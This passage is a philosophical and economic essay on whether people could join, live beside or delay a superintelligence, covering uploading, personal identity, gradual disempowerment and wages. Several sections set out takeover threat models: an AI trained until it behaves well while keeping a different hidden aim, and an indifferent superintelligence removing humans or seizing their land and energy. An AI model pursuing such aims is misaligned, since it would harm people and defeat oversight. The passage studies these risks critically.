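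The usual reply is that emulations can improve as well, and Chalmers includes "enhancing the resulting processes" in his description of uploading. Unlike a brain, an emulation could save a copy of itself before trying a risky change and go back to it if the change went badly. It could try a hundred changes on a hundred copies and keep the best, provided that the copies agreed and somebody had decided what to do with the other 99. It could also add memory without surgery, and skull size and oxygen supply would no longer limit it.

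But researchers would have to know what to change to improve a brain, whereas they can copy one without understanding it. A successful emulation would contain trillions of connections whose purpose nobody had worked out. Even the rules by which those connections change are uncertain, and most current models leave learning out. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* compares the likely effect of getting the rules slightly wrong to that of long-term drug use, in that the person would be recognisably the same but have altered emotions and habits of learning. Experiments on copies could eventually teach researchers a lot about what the connections do and how they change, especially if a superintelligence ran the experiments.

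The harder difficulty is that engineers who enhance an em have to keep enough of its memories, character and values for it to remain the same person. This leaves them fewer designs to choose from than engineers who build a mind from scratch and can use whatever works best. With equal effort, they can match those engineers only if the best designs happen to preserve the person, though they may come close. That could be enough in a world with secure property and enforced laws, where people don't have to be the most capable party to keep what they own. Under open competition it probably wouldn't be, and an em that wanted to stay competitive would have to give up its human traits one after another.

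## Replacing a brain neuron by neuron: whether the person who joins survives

Scanning would probably destroy the brain and leave only a copy, so someone who wants to join a superintelligence might prefer a method that never switches them off. Chalmers describes one in which tiny robots enter the brain and each attach to a neuron. The robot learns how that neuron responds to its inputs and which other neurons it connects to. Once it can simulate the neuron well enough, it takes the neuron's place, perhaps sending the processing to a computer by radio. The robots then move on to other neurons until every neuron has been replaced.

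Nobody can build such robots, and human brain emulation of any kind is probably decades away. But the thought experiment lets philosophers ask separately whether the finished system would have any experiences and whether it would be the same person who began the replacement.

### Why consciousness would probably stay

Chalmers assumes that each device perfectly duplicates its neuron's inputs and outputs, so the person behaves exactly as they would have without the procedure. Their consciousness must vanish suddenly, fade, or stay.

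If consciousness vanished suddenly during the process, replacing one neuron out of 86 billion would end a person's whole inner life. Chalmers suggests dividing that replacement into ten smaller steps. Consciousness would then either fade over the ten steps or vanish at one of them, and that step could be divided too. If it never faded, replacing a fragment of a neuron would eventually have to make the difference between full experience and none, which he considers extremely unlikely.

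If consciousness faded, a person halfway through might see only in black and white. The devices would still pass on the same signals, so she would still sort red apples from green ones and insist that the colours looked vivid. She would be awake and thinking normally, yet badly wrong about her own experience. Chalmers also finds this hard to believe, and concludes that consciousness would stay throughout. In a related argument, he imagines switching control back and forth between the brain and its duplicate. If their experiences differed, the person's experience would keep changing without her noticing, so he infers that the two have the same kind of experience.

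In his reply to a symposium on his 2010 paper, Chalmers grants that fading is logically possible. He adds that the argument shows only that neurons and chips with the same organisation are on a par. It doesn't explain how either produces experience.

Most participants in the expert survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) agreed with him that computers with subjective experience are possible in principle. Gradual replacement was among the arguments for this view.

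### What biological theorists reject

Biological naturalists hold that consciousness depends on properties of living things. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues for this approach in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* and disputes several premises behind neuron replacement. The review *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* calls his article probably the most developed case for the approach.

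He doubts that a silicon device could do everything a neuron does. For example, neurons use nitric oxide, which diffuses freely through cell membranes. The philosopher Rosa Cao points out that a silicon replacement would have to detect it in an infeasible number of places. Some neurons also fire partly to protect themselves from a build-up of damaging molecules, so their signals depend on their metabolism. If the devices leave out these processes, the person will start to behave differently, and Chalmers can no longer appeal to unchanged behaviour.

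Seth also doubts that a digital computer could reproduce the brain's activity exactly, because some of it may depend on continuous electric fields or fine timing. He argues that software can move from one computer to another only because the hardware constantly uses power to correct errors. Brains use so little power that any computations they perform may be inseparable from the tissue.

The philosopher Ned Block objects to a different premise. He argues that if consciousness depends on what neurons are made of, replacing them would change the person's experience whether or not she noticed, so Chalmers's argument assumes what it sets out to prove. In a conversation with the physicist Sean Carroll, Block described people who have both genetic variants that cause common forms of red–green colour blindness. Together they swap the pigments in two types of light-sensitive cell. On certain assumptions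 about how those cells connect to the brain, these people see red where others see green, yet act much like everyone else.

The example suggests that two people's experiences can differ without affecting their behaviour. Fading requires more, because one person would have to lose most of her own experience without noticing. Block's objection still shows that Chalmers relies on a judgement about what is plausible and hasn't proved that fading cannot happen.

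Chalmers has a good answer to doubts about exact copying. An upload only has to match the brain to within its ordinary background noise, and people remain themselves through a fever or a glass of wine. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) notes that if more than neurons' spikes matters, that may only limit which algorithms would work. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) asks critics to specify what a simulation leaves out, so that engineers can include it. Kleiner argues in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems.

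But if metabolism itself makes a neuron conscious, a device could match every signal and still lack consciousness, and no test of behaviour would reveal the loss. Seth says his arguments challenge the idea of a conscious silicon brain but don't disprove it, which seems right.

Seth allows that an artificial system might be conscious if it were "in some relevant sense alive", so on his view, living neurons grown in a laboratory might be acceptable replacements even if chips were not. But people who want to join a superintelligence would replace their neurons to gain speed and capacity, and they would probably gain less of both if the replacements had to keep more of the biology.

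### When the original survives

Even a conscious upload might be someone else, because the same organisation doesn't guarantee the same person. A twin identical to you down to the last molecule would have the same kinds of experience as you, but you would still die if someone killed you and spared the twin.

Philosophers disagree about what does. The table shows how three common views apply to uploading, assuming that the upload is conscious.

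| What survival requires | Scan that destroys the brain | Scan that spares the brain | Gradual replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same living organism | The person dies | Only the original is the person | The person may survive if the body lives on |
| Continuing memories and character, with the right causes | The person probably survives | Both have a claim | The person survives |
| Being the closest continuation of the earlier person | The person survives | Only the original is the person | The person survives |

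In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers that Chalmers cites, 34 percent leaned towards a psychological view of identity and 17 percent towards a biological one. The survey also asked about a teletransporter that destroys a person and builds a duplicate from new matter, which 38 percent called survival and 31 percent called death.

Uploading that spares the brain gives a reason to doubt that anyone would survive a destructive upload. Chalmers imagines that a clinic uploads Dave without harming him, so that BioDave goes home and DigiDave wakes up in a computer. BioDave has the same body and brain as before, and most people would say that he is Dave and DigiDave is a copy. The clinic would create DigiDave in the same way if it destroyed the brain. If DigiDave is only a copy when BioDave lives, it is hard to see how killing BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave.

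An optimist could answer that a person survives as whoever continues them most closely. DigiDave would then be Dave only if BioDave were dead, so Dave's survival would depend on what happened to somebody else. The optimist could instead answer that both are Dave, but then they would be the same person as each other, even while one is swimming in the sea and the other is reading in a virtual library.

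Derek Parfit, whose 1984 book *Reasons and Persons* shaped this debate, argued that what matters in survival is the continuation of memories, intentions and character, rather than identity. He imagined surgeons putting the two halves of a person's brain into two bodies, with both halves working well. Two people would wake up, each remembering the earlier life and intending to carry on with it. They cannot both be identical to the original person, because they are not identical to each other. Yet if only one half had survived, many people would say that the patient had lived, and the success of the other half hardly makes the operation fatal. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival can hold between one person and two successors, even though identity cannot.

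On Parfit's view, Dave gets what he should want from DigiDave, whether or not BioDave survives. But suppose the clinic calls BioDave the next morning, explains that it should have destroyed his brain, and asks him to come back so it can. If Parfit is right, BioDave would lose little more than his memories of one evening, since DigiDave has the rest. Nearly anyone would refuse. Parfit's followers can call this refusal an instinct that philosophy should correct, but anyone who cannot accept that answer has a strong reason to avoid the destructive scan too.

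### When the change is slow

Gradual replacement is a problem for the view that uploading kills the person. Suppose surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. After the first month he is surely still Dave, and no later replacement seems different enough from the first to kill him. Identity is transitive, so if he is the same person from each month to the next, he is the same person at the end as at the start.

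A pessimist who denies that Dave survives the gradual replacement of his brain has to name the month in which he dies, and then the neuron whose replacement kills him. Alternatively, survival could come in degrees, so that Dave dies a little each month. But the body also replaces much of the matter in a brain over the years, and few people think that this gradually kills them. Chalmers is reasonably confident that a person would survive gradual replacement. He also leans towards optimism about destructive scans, but would hesitate before undergoing one.

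It may be hard to argue that a person survives gradual replacement but not scanning. If replacing the brain over 100 months is safe, replacing it over 100 hours seems safe too, and so does replacing it over 100 seconds, and finally all at once. Keith Wiley and Randal Koene used this reasoning to argue that people should accept both methods or reject both. They estimate that replacing 1,000 neurons a second would take about 1,000 days, and they see no point at which going faster could start to kill the person.

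In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, Weber replies that speed matters even for a car. If a garage replaces the car's parts over many years, you still have your old car, but if it replaces them all overnight, you have a new one. He explains this by immanent causation, in which an object's earlier states cause its later ones from within. A new part has to work alongside the old ones for a while before it becomes part of that process.

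Weber illustrates this with an object of 100 parts, in which a new part needs three units of time to count as old. Once the process is under way, replacing one part per unit leaves 97 old parts, replacing five leaves 85, and replacing ten leaves 70. At 34 parts per unit, all the original parts would be gone before any new one had become old, so nothing internal would connect the later object to the earlier one.

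This is a reason to replace neurons slowly, but how slowly is unclear, because Weber gives no way to measure how long an artificial neuron takes to become part of a brain. If it takes a second, a person could safely finish in an afternoon, but if it takes a year, more than a third of the brain would count as new at any one time, even on the 1,000-day schedule. The patient would feel the same in both cases, since every device sends the right signals from the start.

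### Schneider's objections and Chalmers's reply

In the symposium on Chalmers's paper, the philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider doubt that anyone could survive either method. They argue that a destructive upload could move a person from Australia to the United States without the person passing through the places in between, and physical objects don't move that way. Chalmers replies that a university can move to another town by decree. So some things can jump from place to place, but a university exists partly because people agree that it does, and a person in pain doesn't seem to exist in that way.

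They raise the same objection to gradual replacement, because they think there must be a moment when the computer assembles the data and the new person begins. Chalmers has a better answer here. No such moment occurs in his version, since each device joins a brain that is already working. At every stage there is one complete system, first 99 percent biological, then 98 percent, and so on.

Corabi and Schneider also point out that if gradual uploading could carry a stream of consciousness into one computer, it could carry it into two, and one person cannot become two. Chalmers answers that a second set of devices would only be a backup unless it affected the brain. If both sets affected it, they would form a single system, and if that system later split, the result would be like Parfit's divided brain. He adds that such cases are no harder for uploading than for ordinary brains. That is true,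 but it offers little comfort to someone who would face the problem only by uploading.

Schneider's practical advice doesn't depend on whether these arguments are right. In her 2019 book *Artificial You*, she recommends "metaphysical humility" about claims that people could survive a move to a new material or a drastic change to their brains. Since philosophers don't agree on what a person is, she thinks buyers should be very wary of a company that promises to preserve one.

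Other contributors disagreed with Chalmers. Barry Dainton thinks that a person survives gradual uploading, because the stream of consciousness never breaks, but not destructive uploading. Susan Blackmore thinks that there is no lasting self to preserve. Chalmers has some sympathy with her view. He suspects that if there is no deep fact about survival, people have no special reason to care about their own future selves, uploaded or biological, although he cannot stop caring about his.

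### An enhanced person who outgrows her aims

These arguments all concern devices that do exactly what neurons did. But someone whose new brain works exactly like the old one is no closer to joining a superintelligence. To join one, she has to think in ways she couldn't before, so Chalmers can no longer assume that her behavior will stay the same. She could replace her neurons first and enhance the new brain later, but the arguments would then cover only the replacement.

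Vinge thought that anyone who lived long enough would need such enhancement, because a mind that stayed at the same capacity for a few thousand years would come to resemble a repeating tape loop. But once a mind had grown great enough and looked back, he asked, "what fellow-feeling can it have with the soul that it was originally?"

Suppose Ruth, a 40-year-old nurse, lists the 100 things she cares about most. Each month she accepts an upgrade that makes her more intelligent and replaces one item on the list with something she has come to find more worthwhile. In the tenth month she leaves nursing for medical research, because she can now help far more patients that way. By the fiftieth, cello suites are too simple to interest her, so she gives up the cello for a kind of music no human could follow. After 99 months, only her daughter is left from the original list. Ruth still loves her, but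 thinks so fast that a ten-minute phone call feels like a month. After the hundredth upgrade, she no longer minds letting a simple program answer her daughter's calls.

Each Ruth shares 99 of her 100 aims with the Ruth of the month before, but the last shares none with the first. In Parfit's terms, Ruth has continuity, which is an unbroken chain in which each stage has strong links to the next. Connectedness consists of direct links between two particular stages, and memories are the only such links left between the first Ruth and the last. Chalmers thinks it reasonable to say that a person survives a complete overhaul if each stage is psychologically continuous with the one before, so he could say that Ruth joined. But the nurse who wrote the list got roughly what she would have got by dying and leaving everything to a stranger who knew her life story.

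Ruth agreed to every upgrade, but by the time she agreed to the later ones, the earlier ones had changed what she wanted. The nurse she had been before the upgrades never agreed to the last one and would have been horrified by it.

Ordinary life also changes people's aims, and nobody says that a woman of 60 has replaced the six-year-old who wanted to be a train driver. The reason for the change seems to matter. The first Ruth could understand moving from nursing to research, because research serves the patients she already cared about, but nobody could give her a reason she would accept for leaving her daughter with a program. If changes count as growth only when the earlier person could accept the reasons for them, Ruth survived for some of the 100 months, and then someone else took her place.

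The test isn't perfect, because the first Ruth might not understand some good reasons, and a far more intelligent Ruth could probably talk her into bad ones. Vinge expected the later being to be everything the original was and vastly more, but it could remember the original's aims without acting on them, as the woman of 60 does with trains.

Keeping the steps small also takes time. Kurzweil expects people's intelligence to grow a millionfold between the late 2030s and 2045. In steps of 10 percent, that would take 145 upgrades (ln 1,000,000 / ln 1.1 ≈ 145), or about one every three weeks for eight years. Ruth could slow down to check each change against her original list, perhaps by giving an unaltered copy of herself the power to refuse an upgrade, but the machines she was trying to keep up with could continue improving in the meantime.

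### Choosing without knowing whether you would survive

If Seth is right about consciousness, Ruth's experience would end at some point during full replacement with silicon, and what remained would talk like her but experience nothing. If a strict biological view of identity is right, a scan would produce a conscious person who was not Ruth. In either case, Ruth would die by joining the superintelligence, but she would survive if she only watched. An implant that left her brain in place would avoid this problem, but her own thinking would stay slow.

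Trying the procedure on other people wouldn't show whether it preserves a person. Suppose Ruth is 70 percent confident that it does, and her neighbour goes first. Afterwards, the neighbour says she is still herself. A perfect functional duplicate would say this whether or not the original had survived, so Ruth should still be 70 percent confident.

Chalmers expects most people to be convinced that the procedure preserves the person once their friends and relatives have had it, and to find the idea that it killed them faintly ridiculous. He compares doubting that uploads are conscious to doubting that people of another ethnicity or gender are. The comparison assumes that the difference in material is irrelevant to consciousness, which biological theorists deny. He is probably right about how people would react, but that is worrying if the procedure does kill people, because it would spread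 anyway.

How much the risk matters depends on what a person would give up. At 70 percent, a man with a month to live risks that month for the chance of a very long life. Ruth would risk perhaps 40 good years. If she waits, she can still choose later, whereas nobody can undo a destructive upload. But waiting is better for her only if an unaltered person can live safely among superintelligent machines in the meantime.

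## Living beside a superintelligence: whether watching is a stable position

Ruth can put off replacing her neurons only if she can count on food, shelter and safety in a world where nobody needs her work. She might need these for decades, and she would have little power to defend them.

### Chalmers's case against isolation and inferiority

Chalmers thinks many people would dislike isolation because it would keep them from seeing progress elsewhere, as in a country that shut out foreign ideas and technology. This would matter less if the superintelligence cared about people, because it could send medicines across the border. People who preferred a familiar life might not miss the other advances.

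The bigger problem is that isolation lasts only as long as the stronger side permits it. The people of North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, have almost no contact with outsiders. They drive visitors off with arrows, but their main protection is an Indian law that forbids anyone to go near. They had no part in making that law and may not know it exists.

Chalmers thinks inferiority may be unworkable because the machines would almost certainly run enormously faster than people. He also thinks it would greatly diminish the significance of people's lives.

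Speed is the weaker objection. At a million times human speed, a machine would experience about 58 days while a person spoke for five seconds. That rules out ordinary teamwork, but the machine could still look after the person. A web server performs millions of operations between a customer's keystrokes and still serves the customer. A superintelligence could leave its conversations with people to a small, slow program, as the last Ruth did with her daughter's calls, although people might mind that as much as the daughter would.

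Kindness from the machines would do less to restore human significance. Chalmers accepts that being inferior to them might be more attractive if they valued human happiness above everything else, but he would still much rather be their peer. For example, a doctor whose patients all go to a machine no longer has a part in curing them, even if the machine is kind to her.

Chalmers would not expect people to survive in the long run if a system valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence. Companies and governments are often fairly indifferent to people too, but they have had to keep people alive and reasonably content because they couldn't run without them.

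### Why economies, cultures and states serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any machine setting out to take it. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and also because the systems depend on them. As AI replaces human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.

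Companies pay wages because they need workers. The workers spend their wages, so other companies compete to make what they want. When a machine can do a job for less, a company that keeps its workers loses business to one that replaces them. As wages shrink, companies earn less by supplying households and more by supplying one another with chips, power and data centres, so the economy can stop serving people without anyone deciding that it should.

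Culture has depended on people to invent ideas and pass them on, but AI can also write songs, run news channels and keep lonely people company. If a belief left its followers too ill or too poor to work, it tended to die out with them, or rival groups overtook them. Once society no longer depends on human work, an idea can spread widely while ruining the lives of those who hold it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the paper, accepts this point.

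Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. A ruler who impoverishes the population loses revenue, and soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. If AI companies supply the revenue and machines do the policing, a government has much less to lose by ignoring the public. Elections might continue, but officials would increasingly rely on AI to draft laws and explain them.

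Each loss makes the others worse. For example, when people have less money, they have less influence over politicians, who then have less reason to protect people's incomes. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could become effectively irreversible.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people are numerous and prosperous but have permanently lost any meaningful influence over civilisation's direction. By its definition, people are permanently disempowered only if they have also lost every realistic means of regaining that influence, so dependence on machines isn't enough. Airline passengers depend completely on the pilot, but they can choose another airline next time, and their government can ground the fleet.

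### What an hour of work would be worth

The usual economic reason for expecting people to keep their jobs is comparative advantage. Suppose an hour of machine time can produce either $100 worth of chip design or ten pages of translation. A person can translate one page an hour and can't design chips at all. The machine is better at both jobs, but every ten pages it translates cost its owner $100 of chip design. The owner therefore gains by paying a person less than $10 a page to translate instead.

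This works only while machine time is scarce. If the owner can rent another machine for $5 an hour, ten more pages cost $5, or $0.50 each. Nobody would then pay a person much more than $0.50 for a page that takes them an hour, except as a favour. Adding machines would also push down the price of chip design until a machine earned little more than $5 an hour from it, instead of the $100 that had protected the translator's wage.

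At $0.50 an hour, someone who worked 2,000 hours a year would earn $1,000, or $2.74 a day. The World Bank counts people who live on less than $3 a day as extremely poor. Cheap machine labour would lower the price of many goods, so $1,000 would buy more than it does now. But cheap labour would do less to lower the price of things that machines also use, such as land and energy. The owner of a field could earn more by covering it with solar panels for a data centre than by growing the translator's wheat.

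A shortage of chips could delay the fall in wages. If machines rented for $300 an hour, translating a page would cost $30. But better software would counteract the shortage, since a machine that translated 600 pages an hour would bring the cost back to $0.50 a page.

Wages could rise before they fall, so rising pay is poor evidence that a job is safe. A translator whose machine does nine tenths of the work on each page can finish ten times as many pages, and she may earn more than before. When the machine can also do the remaining tenth, her pay falls to the price of the machine's work.

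The limit doesn't apply where customers want a person to do the work. Go fans still watch human professionals, and some parents will want a human teacher at almost any price. But these customers need money too. A village of onlookers could pay one another for lessons and haircuts indefinitely, but they couldn't buy electricity from outside unless some of them earned money there.

### Who owns the machines

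That income would have to come from owning part of the machine economy or from a government that shared out the economy's proceeds. Suppose Ruth has $100,000 in shares and her neighbour has none. If the economy grew by 30 percent a year and the shares kept pace, Ruth would have about $1.4 million after ten years. Her neighbour would still have no shares and could no longer earn a living.

A guaranteed income could support people who had no wages. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. If it grew tenfold and governments divided a tenth of it equally among 8 billion people, each would receive $15,000 a year. People could therefore live decently on even a small share of what the machines produced, if their claim to it were secure.

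The main published objection to the claim that everyone would lose power is also based on ownership. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if machines earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If machines did earn wages, these could fall to the cost of running them, as in Hanson's economy of copied minds. Governments could also tax machine income at more than 50%. The post therefore predicts that power will become concentrated in a few people. It estimates roughly that all humans losing power, even though AI does what its developers intend, is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't do what they intend.

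That is a good objection to the claim about humanity as a whole, but it gives little reassurance to people without shares. Even people with shares could lose influence as they grew richer. If Ruth spent part of her returns and her wealth grew 8 percent a year, while other owners reinvested everything and theirs grew 10 percent, her wealth would halve relative to theirs about every 38 years. After the first 38 years, she would be more than 18 times as rich but have about half as much influence over what the economy produced.

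Income from capital also depends entirely on a government that enforces property rights. Unlike a worker who loses her savings, a pensioner who loses his pension may be unable to earn more and may go hungry. Legal titles can outlast the power that once went with them. Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, collects money in the king's name, but he has no say in how the government spends it.

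*Position* (2026), a position paper on taxing AI, compares the danger to that in states that live on oil. Their governments have less reason to look after citizens because they don't depend on taxing citizens' work. The paper names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and claims that most people in such states live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where the government has passed on much of the oil money through public jobs and subsidies while giving citizens little political power. These two countries are therefore a closer match for life beside a superintelligence than the paper's description suggests, since people who only watch may also live comfortably as long as their rulers still think it wise to pay them.

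Norway was already a democracy with strong institutions when it found oil, and its citizens kept control of the money. This supports the paper's recommendation that governments start taxing AI before they stop needing their citizens.

### Whether people would resist in time

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that they include feedback that makes each loss worse, but none that would slow the process. In reality, people organise, politicians exploit their anger, and countries adopt technology at different speeds. How people interpret AI matters as much as what it does. Just as a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, the expectation of superintelligence could set off a social upheaval before any such machine exists. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity".

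A reader in an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* makes a similar point, arguing that if people were starving while the economy built gold statues to AI gods, a politician could surely win an election by promising to stop this. The critique *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that a gradual danger leaves time to study it, and that people could ask capable AI for help.

Jedlička is right that opposition is likely, but it can work only while people still have something to withhold. A strike by dockers closes a port only if the port can't run without them. In a fully automated economy, a general strike wouldn't stop production, and employers would save on wages. Opposition could also start a conflict that harmed everyone, so the outcome isn't safe just because opposition is likely.

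Timing is even harder if each step looks like progress. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that people will compete against teams of people and AI before they compete against AI alone. If those teams win because they are faster, even though their work departs from human values, important parts of the economy could drift away from what people want while people still appear to be running them.

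In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a member of Kulveit's team argues that giving every citizen a fully loyal AI adviser might not be enough, because the advisers might not solve problems that require everyone to act together. In an arms race between neighbouring states, for example, cleverer diplomats might find a settlement, or they might find cleverer ways to commit their own side to threats. He says he isn't certain, and that the outcome depends on whether cooperation gets easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter.

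History offers some support to both sides. British monarchs lost nearly all their power but kept their titles, which shows that a formal ruler can become a figurehead. But one king was executed and another deposed along the way, so the change did not happen quietly. People with formal power over the machines would probably notice that they were losing real control, and some would fight.

### Why an indifferent superintelligence might leave no onlookers

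Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect a much faster and worse end. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers train an AI until it behaves well rather than writing its aims into it, so it may end up with an aim that only happened to produce good behaviour during training. Evolution, for example, favoured people who had many descendants, but people still invented contraception.

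A superintelligence could pursue almost any such aim better with more energy and raw materials. People would be using some of both and might build a rival superintelligence, so the first superintelligence would have reasons to remove them even if it felt no hostility towards them. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would easily succeed.

A superintelligence might also kill people just by expanding. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, and the Earth absorbs roughly 6,000 times as much from the Sun. If machines doubled energy use on the Earth every two years, their waste heat would equal that sunlight after about 25 years, and the planet would be far too hot to live on.

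Trade wouldn't protect people either. Comparative advantage shows that both sides can gain from an exchange, but it assumes that neither can take what the other has. If a person's work is worth $0.50 an hour and the land that feeds them is worth more as the site of a power plant, a superintelligence that doesn't respect property rights gains by taking the land.

The most hopeful reply is that a superintelligence could spare people while giving up almost nothing. The Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so a superintelligence that could build in space would need to care only very slightly about people to leave them their share. Yudkowsky has answered that someone with $170 billion doesn't give a stranger $77, the same fraction of his fortune, just because he wouldn't miss it. That answer is fair if the machine doesn't care at all, but AI systems learn from an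 enormous amount of human writing and might pick up a faint concern for people. The concern would have to be of the right sort, since a machine could also care about people in a way that led it to change them or keep them in a zoo. It would also have to hold from the beginning, while all the machine's factories were still on the Earth.

Hanson has argued that it matters more for machines to obey the law than to share people's values. If many machines needed property law to deal with one another, they might keep it for people too. Chalmers doubts this, because a machine much more powerful than people would have little incentive to obey their laws, and its own laws might protect people no better than human laws protect ants. He also leans towards Hume's view that any degree of intelligence can go with any aims, rather than Kant's view that a fully rational being would be moral, which would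 make a superintelligence benign.

Critics also dispute the comparison with evolution, because evolution had no foresight, whereas developers can examine a model, test how it behaves in unusual situations and train it again. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers can do this only while the machine is too weak to resist, and that a method that works on weak systems may fail the first time it has to work on a strong one.

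The argument is strong on what an indifferent superintelligence would do but much weaker on how likely a superintelligence is to be indifferent, because nobody has trained one and the available comparisons support different conclusions. People who only watched would still suffer all the harm if they misjudged whether it was indifferent.

Vinge suspected that extinction might not be the scariest possibility. He thought machines might use minds of roughly human ability as components of larger systems, and that these minds might be devoted to a single task to a degree that would put a person today in a mental hospital. He thought they might also be the nearest thing to humans left.

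### What researchers have expected

Few surveys ask about people's place after a singularity. Emerj's *After the Singularity, Will Humans Matter?* reports on interviews with 32 AI researchers. Sixty-three percent expected people to have a role, 33 percent thought it could go either way, and only one researcher was sure that people would become irrelevant. The published percentages all fit a total of 27 answers, so five researchers probably didn't answer this question.

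Most had very different roles in mind. About 22 percent expected people to steer the machines, either by directing them or by using them as tools, and 30 percent expected people to find some niche among other kinds of intelligence. Hanson saw biological humans as rich capitalists who direct their spending from a distance. Andras Kornai expected the rich to live comfortably and the poor to be ignored. Joscha Bach thought human minds would have to change to compete with machines, until they lost every relevant trace of humanity.

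The survey is small, and its earliest forecast window opened in 2021, so it is weak evidence of what researchers think now. Müller and Bostrom asked a larger group in 2012 and 2013 about the long-run effects of machines that could do most human jobs. On average, respondents gave a 52 percent chance of a good or extremely good outcome and an 18 percent chance of an existential catastrophe. The most-cited AI authors put the chance of catastrophe at 8 percent, while people at two conferences on general AI put it at 24 percent. A good outcome could involve people watching a superintelligence, joining it or steering it, so these figures don't show that respondents thought onlookers would be safe.

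### Vinge's benevolent gods and Banks's Culture

Vinge cites a rule, which he attributes to Good, as a reason why superintelligent machines might treat unaltered people kindly: treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. A superintelligence might follow the rule if it expected to meet something greater than itself. Vinge liked the idea, but said that most of his friends didn't believe it because it is so hard to say what the superior would gain by following it.

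Vinge also imagined a willing slave with 1,000 times its master's abilities, which could grant every safe wish and have 99.9 percent of its time left over. People would live among benevolent gods in a universe they never really understood. He added that one of his own wishes might be to become one of those gods. If many people shared that wish, watching could end even though it was safe and comfortable, because people would keep leaving to join the gods.

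The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks described such a world in detail in his Culture novels, published between 1987 and 2012. Vastly intelligent machines called Minds run the Culture's starships and artificial worlds. Its citizens don't need money or work, typically live for several centuries, and can alter their bodies or leave. The Minds think far faster than people but talk to them easily and seem to enjoy their company. If machines like that are possible, Chalmers's worry about speed isn't a serious obstacle to living beside them.

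Banks was less reassuring about influence. In *The Player of Games* (1988), the Culture sends a champion game player called Gurgeh to a cruel empire that chooses its ruler through a very complicated game. His success helps bring down the empire, but he learns only afterwards that the Culture's machines had planned it. In *Consider Phlebas* (1987), a few dozen people among trillions have intuitions good enough for the Minds to consult them. Everyone else depends on the Minds' goodwill, which Banks could assume because he was writing fiction.

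### What Bostrom thinks people could still value

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom assumes goodwill and good government and asks what people would do all day in a "solved world", where machines can do every practical task better than people. Losing paid work is the shallow part of the problem, because people could fill their time with hobbies and family life. Bostrom argues that machines could make much of that unnecessary too. People wouldn't need to exercise if a drug kept them fit, or to study if a device could put the knowledge into their brains. Even a devoted parent might wonder whether a robot would be better at putting their child to bed.

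He finds several things that would still be worth having:

- Pleasure, which technology could make much greater and more constant than it is now.
- Rich experience, such as taking pleasure in something beautiful or true.
- Activity that people value for its own sake, such as playing music.
- Artificial purpose, which people create by setting themselves a goal and ruling out the easy ways to reach it, as a climber does by refusing a helicopter.
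- Ties to other people and to traditions, which can give someone a reason to do a thing personally.

The last of these is the best answer to Chalmers's worry about significance, because it doesn't require people to be good at anything. Ruth's daughter wants her mother to answer the phone. A program might be wittier and more patient, but the daughter would still feel cheated if she found out it had answered instead. Similarly, if someone promised a dying friend to do something in person, no machine can keep that promise for them.

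Some of the other remedies would suit people who join a superintelligence better than those who only watch. Bostrom suggests that technology could alter people's brains to prevent boredom or strengthen their sense of purpose, but people who want to remain unaltered would have to refuse these changes. They could still play games and look after one another, as people do now, though they might get bored over several centuries.

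## Delaying superintelligence and enhancing people first: whether the choice can be postponed

Banks could make the Minds in his novels kind, but real people would have to decide what a superintelligence wants, or whether anyone builds one, while they still had the power to. Several groups propose to give them more time. Vinge argued in 1993 that nobody could hold such a machine back for long.

### Why Vinge thought competition would defeat any ban

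"If the technological Singularity can happen, it will," Vinge wrote in 1993. He expected progress to continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. He argued that each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids one only lets someone else have it first. Fisher and Severini (2025) point out in *Making AI Inevitable* that Vinge had not made this claim about competition in human society when he first called the singularity inevitable ten years earlier.

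The argument rests on four assumptions:

- Every step towards superintelligence gives an advantage to whoever takes it.
- Several competitors can take the step, so one who stops does not stop the others.
- Competitors cannot check on one another well enough to rely on an agreement.
- Whoever builds the machine gets to use it.

Vinge thought a superhuman machine would be nobody's tool, which is a reason to doubt that competitors would profit from the last step toward building one. A company gains nothing by being first to build something that takes control away from it. But Vinge also expected the decisive event to surprise even the researchers involved. If competitors profit from every step except the last and cannot tell which step that is, they may keep going anyway.

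Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the situation as a classic prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing whatever the other does. Whether that is right depends on how dangerous the leaders think the machine is. Suppose two countries get these invented payoffs as long as nothing goes wrong:

| | The other country stops | The other country continues |
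|---|---|---|
| Your country stops | 3 | 0 |
| Your country continues | 4 | 1 |

With no risk of catastrophe, continuing is always better. Suppose that if either country continues, there is a chance p of a catastrophe that leaves both with −10. Continuing alone is then worth 4(1 − p) − 10p, which falls below 3 once p exceeds 1/14, or about 7 percent. Above that, each country prefers to stop if it is confident enough that the other will stop too. It has to be about 69 percent confident if the risk is 10 percent, but only about 31 percent confident if the risk is 20 percent.

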